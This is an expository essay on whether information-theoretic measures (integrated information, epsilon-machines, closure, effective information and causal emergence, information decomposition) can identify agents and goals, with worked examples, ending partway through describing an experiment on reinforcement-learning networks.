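Finding an entity does not show that it acts. *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) defines an entity as acting if a different entity could have occupied the same variables in exactly the same surroundings and done something else next. No one could then have predicted what happened from the surroundings alone. The counter acts if its histories count as entities, because it could have been at 1 instead of 2. Random events would also qualify, and Biehl and Polani rely on the choice of entities, or on a future definition of goals, to exclude them.

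### Purposeful behaviour without a boundary

Integrated information theory defines a system's boundary by how its elements causally constrain each other. Researchers put the elements into every possible state, record these constraints, and find the way of dividing the system that loses the least information. That loss is roughly the system's integrated information, Φ. If some part is unconstrained by the rest, Φ is 0. Under the theory, a set of elements with more Φ than any overlapping set is a causal entity with its own boundary.

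*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) applies this to simulated creatures that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Each creature's brain had at most two sensors, two motors and four other elements, and evolution determined the wiring. Of 50 populations, 13 reached a perfect score within 60,000 generations. Six of these evolved brains with feedback loops, but others were purely feedforward, meaning signals ran from sensors to motors without returning.

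All 13 brains seemed to be pursuing the same goal, with equal success. But a feedforward brain has a Φ of 0, so Albantakis says any border around a set of its elements would be arbitrary. One of the brains with feedback contained a causal entity of just two elements. The sensors and motors were outside it, because nothing in the brain affects the sensors and the motors affect nothing in the brain. Albantakis concludes that to know whether goals mean anything to a system, we have to examine what it is as well as what it does.

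Feedback may still matter in practice. When the task required more memory, evolution favoured more integrated brains. Albantakis suggests that such brains need fewer elements and connections. But a large enough feedforward network could do any task, so Φ does not indicate what a system will try to do.

Φ can also depend on how a circuit encodes its states. If the counter stores its four states in two bits as 00, 01, 10, 11, the right-hand bit flips at every step, whatever the left-hand bit is, so Φ is 0. If it uses 00, 01, 11, 10 instead, each bit's next value depends only on the other bit, and Φ is positive. Both circuits count to four in the same way. A defender of the theory can reply that the circuits are physically different and that Φ is meant to describe the physical circuit. That position is coherent, but it makes Φ a poor guide to the counting.

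### Where a trained policy ends

*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the boundary of a trained policy can be drawn in more than one place, even though engineers built the network. Programs that learn video games often shrink the screen image before the network processes it. One can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, which then provides small images, or as part of the agent, which then receives large ones. The program runs identically either way, but the best possible policy may differ, because an agent that receives the large image could in principle use details that the small one lacks.

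One of Jiang's examples can be restated as a maze. The maze has two routes, each ending at a pair of doors with a prize behind one door. On the north route the prize is behind the left door 90% of the time, and on the south route it is there 60% of the time. A light shows which door is correct, but a filter removes the light from the camera image before the image reaches the network.

- If the filter is part of the environment, the agent never receives the light. Its best policy is to go north and open the left door, which wins 90% of the time.
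- If the filter is part of the agent, the agent does receive the light. Its best policy is to open whichever door the light indicates, which always wins, so it has no reason to prefer either route.

A network that always goes north and opens the left door is therefore optimal if the filter is counted as part of the environment, but misses a tenth of the available prizes if the filter is counted as part of the agent. In the second case, any test that infers goals by comparing behaviour with the best possible behaviour might make the missed prizes look like evidence that the network has a goal other than the prize.

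Jiang also points out that the average reward a fixed policy earns from its usual starting conditions is the same under every boundary, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times. The network in the maze wins 90% of the time wherever we draw the boundary. More generally, Jiang suggests basing assumptions and guarantees on averages over data that the system naturally generates. This is useful guidance for designing tests of goals, but we need a reward function to calculate an average reward, so we cannot use it to find out which goal a policy has.

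An agent based on a language model has more candidate boundaries. The model is a network that produces text one piece at a time, using numerical weights set during training. Its context window holds the text it is working from, including its instructions and its own earlier output. The agent may also have tools, such as web search and file storage.

The weights do much to determine what the model does, but they stay constant while it runs. A constant shares no information with anything, so unsupervised agent discovery would discard the weights at its first step. The context window predicts its own future extremely well, because each step adds a little text and keeps nearly all the rest, but the same is true of any document that someone is typing. In most current models, the computation of one piece of text is feedforward, like the simpler animat's brain. There is feedback only if we include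 the context, where each new piece of text becomes an input to the next step. If the model saves a plan to a file and reads it the next day, the file serves as its memory, but a boundary around the weights and context would make the plan an external input.

Intervention shows a system's boundary more clearly than observation does, but where the boundary falls depends on the intervention. Suppose two copies of a model run from the same stored weights, each with its own context. Editing one context changes only that copy's behavior, whereas editing the weights changes both. Someone investigating a single harmful conversation would therefore have reason to count two agents, while someone deciding whether to retrain the model would have reason to count one.

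## Epsilon-machines and the states a process needs

Once a system's boundary is settled, we still have to decide which internal states it has. The input-ignoring counter could have four states, one for each number, or astronomically many, one for each arrangement of its electrons. Computational mechanics, a theory of prediction in random processes, offers a way to work out the states from the system's behaviour alone. It puts two histories in the same state when they give the same probabilities for what happens afterwards.

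### Causal states

A process here is an endless sequence of symbols, one per time step, together with the probability of every stretch of symbols. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, treat two pasts as equivalent if every possible future is equally likely after either of them:

past₁ ~ past₂ if and only if P(future | past₁) = P(future | past₂) for every future

Each class of equivalent pasts is a causal state. A fair coin has one causal state, because earlier tosses don't change the odds of the next one. A signal that alternates between 0 and 1 has two causal states, corresponding to whether the last symbol was 0 or 1. An observer who knows the causal state can discard the rest of the record and still predict the future just as well.

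The name "causal states" is misleading. Shalizi and Crutchfield say they use causation only in an extremely weak sense, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States* (Brodu, 2011) gives the example of sneezing and coughing, which predict illness well but do not cause it.

The epsilon-machine of a process consists of its causal states and the probabilities of moving between them, with each move labelled by the symbol the process emits. The present state and the next symbol determine the next state, so an observer who knows the state can keep track of it by reading the symbols. The statistical complexity is the entropy of the causal states, which is the average number of bits an observer must remember to predict as well as possible. It is 0 bits for the coin, 1 bit for the alternating signal, and 2 bits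 for the counter, which has four equally likely states.

A process called the even process, one of the examples in Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, shows what the grouping achieves. It has two states:

- In state A, the process emits 0 and stays in A, or emits 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2.
- In state B, it always emits 1 and returns to A.

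Every block of 1s between two 0s therefore has an even length. The process enters B on half of its steps from A and always leaves after one step, so it spends half as much time in B as in A. This gives weights of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. The complexity is (2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3, or about 0.918 bits.

After the record 0111 the process is in B, so the next symbol must be 1. After 01111 it is in A, and the next symbol could be 0 or 1. An observer who looked back only three steps would see 111 in both cases and could not tell them apart. Any fixed window fails in this way when the block of 1s is long enough, but keeping track of the two states works for a block of any length.

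Statistical complexity differs from both randomness and the information that the past shares with the future. The coin is as unpredictable as a two-symbol process can be, but its complexity is 0. Barnett and Crutchfield's golden mean process never emits two 0s in a row, and after a 1 it is equally likely to emit 0 or 1. Like the even process, it has two states with weights 2/3 and 1/3, so its complexity is also 0.918 bits. The even process's past and future share the full 0.918 bits, because an observer can work out which state the process was in by counting the 1s before the next 0. In the golden mean process they share only about 0.25 bits, so an observer has to remember more about the past than the later output will reveal.

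### Three theorems

Shalizi and Crutchfield compare the causal states, S, with every rival way, R, of sorting pasts into states. They prove three things:

1. No rival predicts better. For futures of any length, H(future | R) ≥ H(future | S), where each side is the uncertainty about the future that remains, on average, once the state is known.
2. No rival that predicts equally well needs less memory, so H(R) ≥ H(S).
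3. Any rival that predicts equally well with the same amount of memory is the same set of states under different names, except perhaps for pasts that have probability 0.

The proofs rest on the fact that a rival description can split a causal state without predicting any worse, but loses accuracy if it mixes two of them. For example, the even process can be described with three states by separating "in A after a 0" from "in A after a pair of 1s". The three states are equally likely, so this description takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and predicts no better than two states do. Merging A and B instead reduces the memory to 0 bits, but raises the average uncertainty about the next symbol from 0.67 bits to 0.92. Any rival description that predicts as well as possible must therefore be a subdivision of the causal states. Its current state determines the causal state, so it carries at least as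 much information.

These results make the epsilon-machine the best candidate so far for a description that nobody chose. Shalizi and Crutchfield say the goal is "to let the process describe itself, on its own terms". The rule is to predict as well as possible with as little memory as possible, and there is a proof that only one description satisfies it. Some ways of redescribing the process also leave the result unchanged. Renaming the symbols one for one has no effect, and the two wirings of the counter that gave different values of Φ both give 2 bits.

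Dennett's rival interpreters could disagree because each tolerated some errors, and the theorems exclude such rivals by allowing no errors. Shalizi and Crutchfield expect a series of machines, each the smallest for its level of accuracy, to run from a single state with no memory to the full epsilon-machine. Someone who accepts a little error for a simpler description has to choose a machine from this series. Accepting some error is hard to avoid in practice, because no finite record can show that two pasts have exactly the same future. Software that builds epsilon-machines from data therefore needs a threshold for how similar two pasts' futures must be to count as the same.

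### What the observer still chooses

The theorems assume a given process that produces discrete symbols at discrete times, with exactly known probabilities that do not change over time. They also assume that predictions use only the process's own past. To apply them to a physical system, someone must first turn it into such a sequence.

The time step is the simplest example. The alternating signal needs 1 bit, but an observer who samples every second step sees only 0s or only 1s, and a constant signal needs 0 bits. (If runs start at random points, the first sample still separates the all-0 runs from the all-1 runs, but there is nothing to track within a run.) The counter needs 2 bits when we sample every step, 1 bit when we sample every second step, and 0 bits when we sample every fourth.

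The memory needed to predict the counter also depends on which variable is recorded, but recording less does not always reduce it. Recording only whether the counter shows an odd or even number reduces the memory to 1 bit. Recording only whether it shows 0 produces the sequence 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and so on, which still takes 2 bits because predicting the next 1 requires counting the 0s.

Shalizi and Crutchfield also point out that the causal states are the smallest set of states only for predicting futures of every length. An observer who wants to predict only the next symbol of that last sequence needs to know only whether it will be a 1. That leaves two states, with weights 1/4 and 3/4, and a complexity of 0.81 bits.

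Which model is smallest depends on which models are allowed. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) shows that, for systems with inputs and outputs, the counterpart of the epsilon-machine is the smallest predictive model, where "predictive" means that the model's states contain only information from the past. But some systems have a smaller model if hidden states may have negative "probabilities". The negative numbers cancel out, so the model still gives correct, ordinary probabilities for everything an observer will see. One can object that nothing is ever in a state with probability −0.2, and indeed nobody could run such a model by drawing its states at random. This seems a good reason to exclude these models, but it is an argument about what should count as a state, not a consequence of the uniqueness theorem.

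### Whether the machine detects agency

A policy has inputs, so its states depend on what it has received as well as on what it has done. Barnett and Crutchfield extend the theory to this case with the epsilon-transducer. A history now consists of past inputs and past outputs, and two histories are equivalent if they lead to the same output probabilities whatever inputs come next:

P(future outputs | history₁, future inputs) = P(future outputs | history₂, future inputs), for all future inputs and outputs

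The epsilon-transducer depends only on how a system responds, so it does not change under a function-preserving rewrite, which alters a network's internals but none of its outputs. This is a strength in a test of trained policies. The table shows the results for the five test systems.

| System | Inputs and outputs | What the causal states must hold | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped pendulum | Pushes; angle | Angle and speed | More bits the finer the measurement |
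| Thermostat | Temperature; heater setting | Nothing | 0 bits |
| Input-ignoring counter | Any signal; current number | Position in the cycle | 2 bits |
| Lookup table | Current square; next move | Nothing | 0 bits |
| Planner with a fixed map | Current square; next move | Nothing | 0 bits |

This ranking is nearly backwards as a measure of agency. The lookup table plays the maze perfectly but has only one causal state, because the best move depends only on the current square. It scores the same as a device that outputs "left" for every input. The counter, which responds to nothing, scores higher, and the pendulum can score higher still.

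How much memory a policy needs depends heavily on what its sensors provide. If the maze-solver could see only the walls next to it, many squares would look alike, so it would have to remember where it had been, and its complexity would rise even though its goal was the same. Complexity also depends on the surroundings. For example, a thermostat with a gap between its switching temperatures has two causal states, "on" and "off", and its complexity depends on how often the heater runs.

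The transducer can distinguish the planner from the table if changes to the maze count as inputs. If someone reports each change to the planner and it updates its map, its future moves depend on every report so far, and with 180 places for a wall it may need up to 180 bits. The table ignores the reports and still needs none. The transducer detects this difference in behaviour without anyone opening either system. But a device that stored the reports and displayed them on request would also need 180 bits. The test therefore detects the stored map, and showing that the planner uses the map to navigate would require further evidence.

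It also misses temporary computation. The planner searches its map at every square and then discards the search, so none of that work appears in the causal states, which hold only the information that must last from one step to the next.

### Decisional states

Brodu adds goals to the epsilon-machine with a utility function that compares predictions with what happens. In the example, a person decides whether to put equipment outdoors. Predicting sun scores 1 if the sun shines and −2 if it rains, because rain damages the equipment. Predicting rain scores 0 if it rains and −1 if the sun shines, because the person missed an opportunity. If r is the chance of rain, predicting sun scores 1 − 3r on average and predicting rain scores r − 1, so the person should put the equipment outdoors whenever r is below one half.

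Two causal states belong to the same decisional state if they have the same best predictions and the same expected payoff. Suppose two causal states of the weather both give a 30% chance of rain but differ in how windy it is likely to be. This person's payoffs do not depend on the wind, so the two merge into one decisional state. The person would also put the equipment out in a state with a 10% chance of rain, but Brodu's definition keeps that state separate because its expected payoff is 0.7, compared with 0.1 for the other two.

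The grouping changes with the payoffs. If rain damage cost 10 instead of 2, the equipment should go out only when the chance of rain was below one in six, so it should stay indoors in the 30% states. The weather and its epsilon-machine would not change. In Brodu's account, the epsilon-machine represents the system independently of the user, and the utility function represents what the user knows and wants. Decisional states therefore show which differences in a system matter to someone with a given goal, but they provide no evidence that the system itself has a goal.

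Brodu's method also assumes that a decision does not alter the system under study. That holds for a person watching the weather, but an agent in a maze changes its own next input with every move.

### What "agentic information theory" means by an agent

Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, use the same mathematics to describe agents, but their agent is an observer. It receives a stream of symbols from its environment and interprets them with an internal model to produce other streams, such as a running measure of how unexpected each symbol was. The model is usually the environment's own epsilon-machine, though Crutchfield and Jurgens also consider agents whose model is wrong. In this first version of the theory, the model is fixed and the agent takes no actions.

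In the even process, such an agent cannot be sure whether the environment is in A or B as long as it has seen only 1s. After the first 0, it knows the environment is in A, because only A emits 0 and the process then stays in A. Crutchfield and Jurgens call this synchronisation. From then on, the significance of a 1 depends on the agent's state. In A, a 1 carries 1 bit of information because it had a probability of one half, and in B it carries none because it was certain. An agent that wrongly took the process for a fair coin would assign 1 bit to every symbol and miss the pattern.

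This is a theory of how a predictor works, and Crutchfield and Jurgens grant that their "rather literal notion of cognition" falls short of what animals have. The theory does not yet include goals. A weather station with a good forecasting program would qualify as an agent, whereas the lookup table that reaches the exit every time probably would not, because it predicts nothing. The theory also doesn't identify agents, since the researcher first specifies which part of the world is the agent and which is the environment. Crutchfield and Jurgens intend to relax their simplifying assumptions in later papers.

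### Choosing a scale by closure

One of the choices that the epsilon-machine leaves open, the level of detail, might have a principled answer. A computer program that adds two numbers gives the same result whichever electrons carry the current, so a programmer can predict it without knowing any physics. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, propose looking for levels of description that are self-contained in this way. They start with a detailed process and a coarse-graining of it, and define three kinds of closure:

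- Informational closure holds if the coarse past predicts the coarse future as well as the detailed past does. In symbols, I(coarse past; coarse future) = I(detailed past; coarse future).
- Causal closure compares two sets of states. One sorts coarse pasts by what they predict about the coarse future, which gives the ordinary epsilon-machine of the coarse process. The other sorts detailed pasts by what they predict about the same coarse future. The level is causally closed if the two sets match one for one.
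- Computational closure holds if each causal state of the detailed process falls entirely within one causal state of the coarse process, so that the coarse machine is a simplified version of the detailed one.

Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together. When the coarse description depends only on the present detailed state, both also imply computational closure, but computational closure does not imply either of them. Rosas and colleagues add that causal closure supports conclusions about interventions only if the detailed description omits nothing relevant. Otherwise it identifies the best available predictors, which may not be causes.

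One of their examples is a gas of molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule changes chambers with some fixed probability q. Suppose there are ten molecules and seven are on the left. The chance that the left-hand count falls is 0.7q whichever seven they are. Knowing the individual molecules therefore does not help predict the count, which makes the count closed. The cruder description "are more than half on the left?" is not closed, because the answer is "yes" with either six or nine molecules on the left but can change at the next step only with six. Someone who knows the count can therefore predict the answer better than someone who has only the record of past answers.

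A description of a thermostat that mentioned only its switch would fail the same test. In a draughty room, a temperature reading improves predictions of when the switch will next move, no matter how long the record of its past movements is. A researcher would therefore have to include the temperature because of the system's dynamics, not because of personal preference.

Closure usually doesn't identify a single scale, though, because many scales satisfy it. The most detailed level is always closed because there is no level beneath it, and so is the coarsest level, which gives every state the same label. Rosas and colleagues show that the closed levels form a hierarchy between these extremes. In another of their examples, a walker moves at random around a network of tightly linked communities. The walker's exact position is closed, and so are the community it is in and the size of that community.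 Pure noise also passes the causal and informational tests, since nothing predicts it at any level. Rosas and colleagues deal with noise by comparing the epsilon-machines of the levels, because the machine for noise has a single state and so performs no computation.

They recommend keeping the whole hierarchy as a map of which computations happen at which level, which is reasonable for understanding how a system works. They apply this to a simple neural network that recalls stored patterns. How closely the network's activity matches each pattern can be predicted from earlier values of these matches, without reference to individual neurons. But large epsilon-machines are hard to estimate from data, so the method is not yet easy to apply to large systems.

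The hierarchy cannot serve as a test of agency by itself, because a system can have a closed level without being an agent. The gas, for example, has a closed level but no goal. And if an agent's apparent goal differed between two closed levels, closure would give no reason to prefer either. Choosing between them would require a further rule, such as Erik Hoel's proposal to use the scale with the most effective information.

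## Effective information and the search for a causal scale

Effective information measures how much difference a system's present state makes to its next one. Its value changes with the scale at which the system is described. In *A primer on causal emergence*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2021) argues that the scale where effective information peaks is a fact about the system, and that this scale best captures the system's causes. If he is right, an observer does not have to choose the scale.

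### How the measure works

Ordinary mutual information depends on how often each state happens to occur, so it can differ between two houses with identical thermostats. Effective information removes this dependence by intervention. An experimenter puts the system into each of its n states equally often and records what happens next. The effective information (EI) is the mutual information between the state that the experimenter set and the state that followed:

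EI = H(next state) − H(next state | state set)

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that if a system's transition probabilities are known, the intervention can be calculated without physically manipulating the system.

A switch that reliably controls a light bulb has 1 bit of EI. If the bulb fails to light 20% of the time when the switch is up, EI drops to 0.61 bits. A dial with 256 positions, each producing a different brightness, has 8 bits.

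Two things lower the value. One is noise, when a state could lead to several others. The other is convergence, when several states lead to the same one, so that the outcome does not reveal where the system started. Determinism measures the absence of noise, and degeneracy measures convergence:

determinism = 1 − H(next state | state set) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(next state) / log₂ n

EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

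The input-ignoring counter has a determinism of 1 and a degeneracy of 0, because each number leads to exactly one other and no two lead to the same one. Its EI is therefore 2 bits, the maximum for four states. A system whose states all lead to the same state also has a determinism of 1, but its degeneracy is 1 as well, so its EI is 0.

### A chain with four states

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives an example of a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves to 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. If it is in state 4, it always stays there.

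If an experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, each state also comes next a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. Knowing which state was set leaves three equally likely next states in three cases out of four, and only one in the fourth, so the average remaining uncertainty is 3/4 × log₂ 3, or 1.189 bits. The EI is the difference, 0.811 bits.

We can group states 1 to 3 into a single state, A, and rename state 4 B. Each then always leads to itself. If the experimenter sets A half the time and B half the time, the EI is 1 bit, which is 0.189 bits more than in the detailed description. Hoel calls such a gain causal emergence. The gain is larger if there are more noisy states. With seven noisy states and one fixed state, the EI is 0.54 bits in the detailed description and still 1 bit in the grouped one.

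Hoel explains this by comparing a large-scale description to an error-correcting code. Suppose someone sends a 12-digit binary message by setting the chain's state and letting a receiver read the next state. Using all four states, the sender can send two digits per step and finish in 6 steps, but the noise among states 1 to 3 will probably garble the message. Using only A and B takes 12 steps, but the message arrives without errors. A coarse description likewise has fewer states but can more than make up for the loss by being more reliable.

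### Where the extra information comes from

The gain depends on a change in weights. The experimenter sets one of states 1 to 3 three-quarters of the time in the detailed calculation, but sets A, which consists of the same three states, only half the time in the grouped calculation. If A and B instead kept their inherited weights of 3/4 and 1/4, the uncertainty about the next state would be (3/4) log₂(4/3) + (1/4) log₂ 4, or 0.811 bits. There is no noise to subtract, so the grouped description would have the same effective information as the detailed one.

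An experimenter can also get the extra information without grouping states. Setting state 4 half the time and each of the others a sixth of the time gives 1 bit from the detailed description. The additional 0.189 bits therefore came from the intervention distribution, the probabilities with which the experimenter sets each state.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised this objection in 2017 in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, calling the gain "a normalization issue". If the weights at the two levels are compatible, the detailed state always predicts at least as well as the group, because anyone who knows the detailed state can work out its group.

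Hoel rejects the demand for compatible weights but does not dispute the arithmetic. Hoel argues that, under this demand, measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would require weighting "up" and "down" by the number of microscopic arrangements that make up each position, in effect counting the switch's atoms. Experimenters do not do this; in a randomised trial, they might give each of two treatments to half the patients, regardless of how many microscopic forms each treatment can take.

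This is a good argument against inherited weights, which depend on how finely someone has listed the detailed states. Suppose we look more closely at state 4 and find that it consists of three states that move at random among themselves, as states 1 to 3 do. The inherited weights of A and B are now one half each, and the EI of the detailed description rises from 0.811 bits to 1 bit. But the same example is a problem for Hoel, because the gain from grouping has disappeared even though the system behaves as it did before. Yuan and colleagues defend equal weights by arguing that they make EI depend only on the dynamics, but EI also depends on a list of states that somebody has to draw up.

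*A Law of Emergence* (2025) fixes the weights of the groups and spreads the interventions as evenly as possible within them. This does not settle the dispute, which is about how much weight each group should get. Hoel suggests that a system's surroundings might sometimes provide the distribution, since they push it into some states more often than others. For instance, we could measure how often a house reaches each temperature and use those frequencies for its thermostat. The best scale would then depend on both the thermostat and the house, and it might change if someone moved the thermostat to a warehouse.

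### Groups whose members behave differently

In the four-state chain, setting A has the same effect whichever of states 1 to 3 an experimenter uses. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that Hoel's method also allows groups whose states have different effects. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* gives a medical example. Total cholesterol has two main components, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. The effect of setting a patient's total cholesterol to a medium level therefore depends on the proportions of LDL and HDL, which the total doesn't determine.

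A small change to the chain produces the same problem. Suppose states 1 and 2 lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability. State 3 does the same 85% of the time and leads to state 4 the other 15%. State 4 still always leads to itself. EI still peaks when states 1 to 3 form one group, at 0.85 bits compared with 0.71 for the detailed description. If the experimenter sets A by using state 3, the system has a 15% chance of moving to B, but it has no chance if the experimenter uses state 1 or 2. Hoel's method averages the three probabilities and gives 5%, which is incorrect for all three states.

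Eberhardt and Lee also object that abstraction (grouping states) and marginalisation (leaving out intermediate time steps) do not commute, meaning that the result depends on which comes first. If we follow the detailed states of the modified chain for two steps and then group them, the chance of going from A to B is still 5%, because the system can reach state 4 only from state 3 and never returns to state 3. If we group first and then take two steps, the chance is 5% plus 5% of the remaining 95%, or 9.75%. *Causal Emergence* attributes such problems to Hoel's averaging and to a uniform distribution that is "extraneous to the system under investigation".

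One of Eberhardt and Lee's reviewers, whose comments the journal published, was not fully convinced by the cholesterol example. The reviewer argued that combining causes with opposite effects should reduce the measured causal power, which would count against grouping them. That seems right for cholesterol, but the modified chain shows that grouping causes whose effects differ less can still increase the measured causal power.

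### A dozen measures of causation

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, examined whether the gain is specific to EI by testing more than a dozen measures of causation from fields including philosophy, psychology and statistics. Most of these measures combine sufficiency, the probability that the effect follows the cause, with necessity, the probability that the effect does not occur without the cause.

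Calculating necessity requires deciding what could have happened instead. In one of Comolatti and Hoel's examples, a friend promises to water your plant but doesn't, and it dies. The plant would have lived if the friend had watered it, but also if the Queen of England had. Giving every possibility equal weight makes the Queen as much to blame as the friend. Using only what normally happens is no better, because a light switch's calculated influence on its bulb would then depend on how often people used it. Comolatti and Hoel favour a compromise that considers only states close to the actual one, but they ran their tests with all three approaches.

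Comolatti and Hoel's model had 16 states in two groups of eight and always jumped from one group to the other. They varied how noisy and how convergent the jumps were. For every measure, the two groups scored higher than the 16 states in some cases. The only combination of measure and weighting for which this never happened was EI for the whole system, with each state weighted by how often it occurs in the long run. That combination is close to the comparison Aaronson asked for, and Comolatti and Hoel acknowledge the result.

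The study makes it unlikely that the gain is an artifact of one formula. It does not show that the measures would agree on the best scale, because it compared only two levels and the upper one was noise-free by design.

### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel later conceded, in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Now published*, that the original mathematics had holes and flaws. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025) replaces EI with determinism minus degeneracy, a score that leaves out the system's size. This score equals EI divided by log₂ n and runs from 0 to 1. An alternative version adds average sufficiency to average necessity and subtracts 1.

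The new theory also assigns credit to each step along a path from the most detailed description to coarser ones, instead of selecting a single best scale. A step's credit is the amount by which it raises the score. In the original four-state chain, the most detailed description scores 0.41. Merging states 1 and 2 raises the score to 0.58, and adding state 3 to the group raises it to 1. The first merger's credit is therefore 0.17, and the second's is 0.42.

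*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends this from one path to every possible grouping. A grouping receives credit only if it scores higher than all the finer groupings it could have come from. One example system has a starting state, two states that form a cycle and two end states. Only five of its 52 possible groupings receive credit, and the one that receives the most puts the starting state, the cycle and the end states in separate groups. Jansma and Hoel also designed systems with 877 possible groupings in which only one receives credit.

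Both papers still recommend equal weights at every level, but Jansma and Hoel say that whether emergence exists no longer depends on that choice. The four-state chain provides a way to check this claim.

| Measure | Four states, equal weights | A and B, equal weights | A and B, inherited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in bits | 0.811 | 1 | 0.811 |
| Determinism minus degeneracy | 0.406 | 1 | 0.811 |
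| Average sufficiency | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Average necessity | 0.833 | 1 | 1 |

The claim holds for this chain, since every measure except the number of bits rises even with inherited weights. But the normalised score rises from 0.406 to 0.811 only because the same 0.811 bits are divided by log₂ 2 instead of log₂ 4. Average sufficiency rises because it is easier to predict which of two groups comes next than which of four states. The detailed description can still predict everything the grouped one can. Grouping does not always raise the normalised score, which falls to 0.08 when state 1 is grouped with state 4 and state 2 with state 3.

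Even if some scale shows a gain whatever the weights, the weights can still determine which scale does best. Suppose a system has eight states, of which five move at random among themselves and three stay put. A four-state description groups the five and keeps the other three separate, while a two-state description also groups the three. With equal weights at each level, both have a normalised score of 1, and Hoel's rule for ties selects the four-state description because it is more detailed. With inherited weights, the two-state description wins, scoring 0.95 against 0.77. The version based on sufficiency and necessity avoids this reversal by giving both descriptions a perfect score, but the choice then depends entirely on the tie-break.

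The new theory has an answer to Eberhardt and Lee, but its developers do not apply it consistently. Hoel discards any grouping whose behaviour departs from that of the detailed system over the next five steps. This requirement, which is similar to closure, would exclude the group in the modified chain. Jansma and Hoel dropped it because they found that it made no significant difference to their results. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes other work that maximises EI but also requires the coarse states to predict the detailed ones to an accuracy that someone has to choose.

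Finding the best scale also takes a lot of computation. There are 4,140 ways to group eight states and about 5 × 10¹³ ways to group 20. At a million groupings per second, a computer would take about 20 months to check all the groupings of 20 states, and a circuit with just 20 on/off switches has more than a million states. For networks of 40 states, Jansma and Hoel used a search that builds up groupings step by step and samples only some of the possible paths. This search can miss the best grouping, so its result may depend partly on the search method.

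### What a best scale says about goals

Finding the best causal scale can help us decide which variables a claim about goals should mention. Hoel asks what causes a thermostat to read 20 °C. The room's temperature is necessary for that reading, but the exact arrangement of particles in the room is not, because countless other arrangements would give the same reading. This is a reason to describe any goal the thermostat has in terms of temperature.

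The four-state chain has a best scale but does not steer towards anything. The counter has a perfect normalised score at its most detailed level but does not respond to anything around it. A best scale or a high score is therefore not a reason to think that the thermostat has a goal.

Success in reaching a goal can even lower the score. Suppose the planner always reaches the exit within 50 moves and then stays there. If we start it on a random square, it will be at the exit 50 moves later, so degeneracy is 1 and EI is 0. The lookup table gets the same result, as does the pendulum once friction has brought it to rest. The planner looks purposeful partly because many starting points lead to one end, but under EI this convergence counts as a weakness in the causal structure.

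The measure also does not identify which goal a system has. As long as the exit is in the top right corner, a policy that heads for exits and one that heads for that corner can have the same transition probabilities between squares, and therefore the same EI and the same best scale. An experimenter could distinguish them by moving the exit, but would first have to decide to include the exit's position as a variable.

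## These measures applied to trained neural networks

Statistical complexity does little to distinguish many trained policies. A feed-forward network carries nothing over from one time step to the next, so it has a single causal state and 0 bits of memory, whether or not it can walk or land a spacecraft. Researchers have therefore applied information measures to the internals of networks. A network consists of units, each holding a number called its activation, and weights that set how strongly one unit affects another. An experimenter can record every activation, set any of them by hand and repeat an episode exactly, which nobody can do with a bacterium.

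### Redundancy and synergy

Partial information decomposition is the general name for the four-part division that Krakauer and colleagues applied to a system and its environment. Information that two units provide about a third quantity, Y, is redundant if either unit provides it on its own, unique if only one does, and synergistic if only the two together do.

Mutual information fixes certain sums of these parts but not the parts themselves. With two units there are three equations and four unknowns, so someone has to add a rule. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a common one, which sets the redundancy to the smaller of the two units' individual contributions:

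redundancy = min { I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y) }

The choice of rule can change the result considerably. Activations vary continuously, so researchers often assume that they follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The mutual information between two such variables then depends only on their correlation, r:

I = −½ ln(1 − r²)

The natural logarithm gives the answer in nats, each worth about 1.44 bits. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.14 nats, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.83. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent and have equal variance, and Y is their sum plus independent noise of the same variance. Each unit has an r² of 1/3 with Y and carries 0.20 nats about it, while the two together carry 0.55. Under the rule above, 0.20 nats are redundant and 0.35 are synergistic. If the rule were instead that independent units share no information, each would have 0.20 nats of unique information and the synergy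 would be 0.14. Riedl and Rosas say that no rule is universally preferable, and that the choice of parts, target and timescale "is not given by the theory" either.

Integrated information decomposition extends the method to systems that change over time. The sources are two parts of a system at one time step, and the targets are the same two parts at the next. Information that only the whole carries is called "downward causation" when it is about the next state of a single part, and "causal decoupling" when it is about the next state of the whole.

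### Pigozzi and Levin's experiment

In *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, Pigozzi and Levin (2026) used this decomposition to study networks as they learned. They trained policies by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. The six simulated tasks ranged from holding a motorised pendulum upright to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. For each task they used two training algorithms and two architectures, one feed-forward and one recurrent, meaning that some of its units also receive activations from the previous step. Ten random seeds for each combination gave 240 training runs. They tested every network in ten episodes at each of 21 points in its training, or 50,400 episodes in total.

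In each episode they recorded 64 hidden units, which lie between the network's input and its choice of action. They then calculated a score as follows:

1. They transformed each unit's activations to bring their distribution close to a bell curve. About 29% of the units still failed a test for this.
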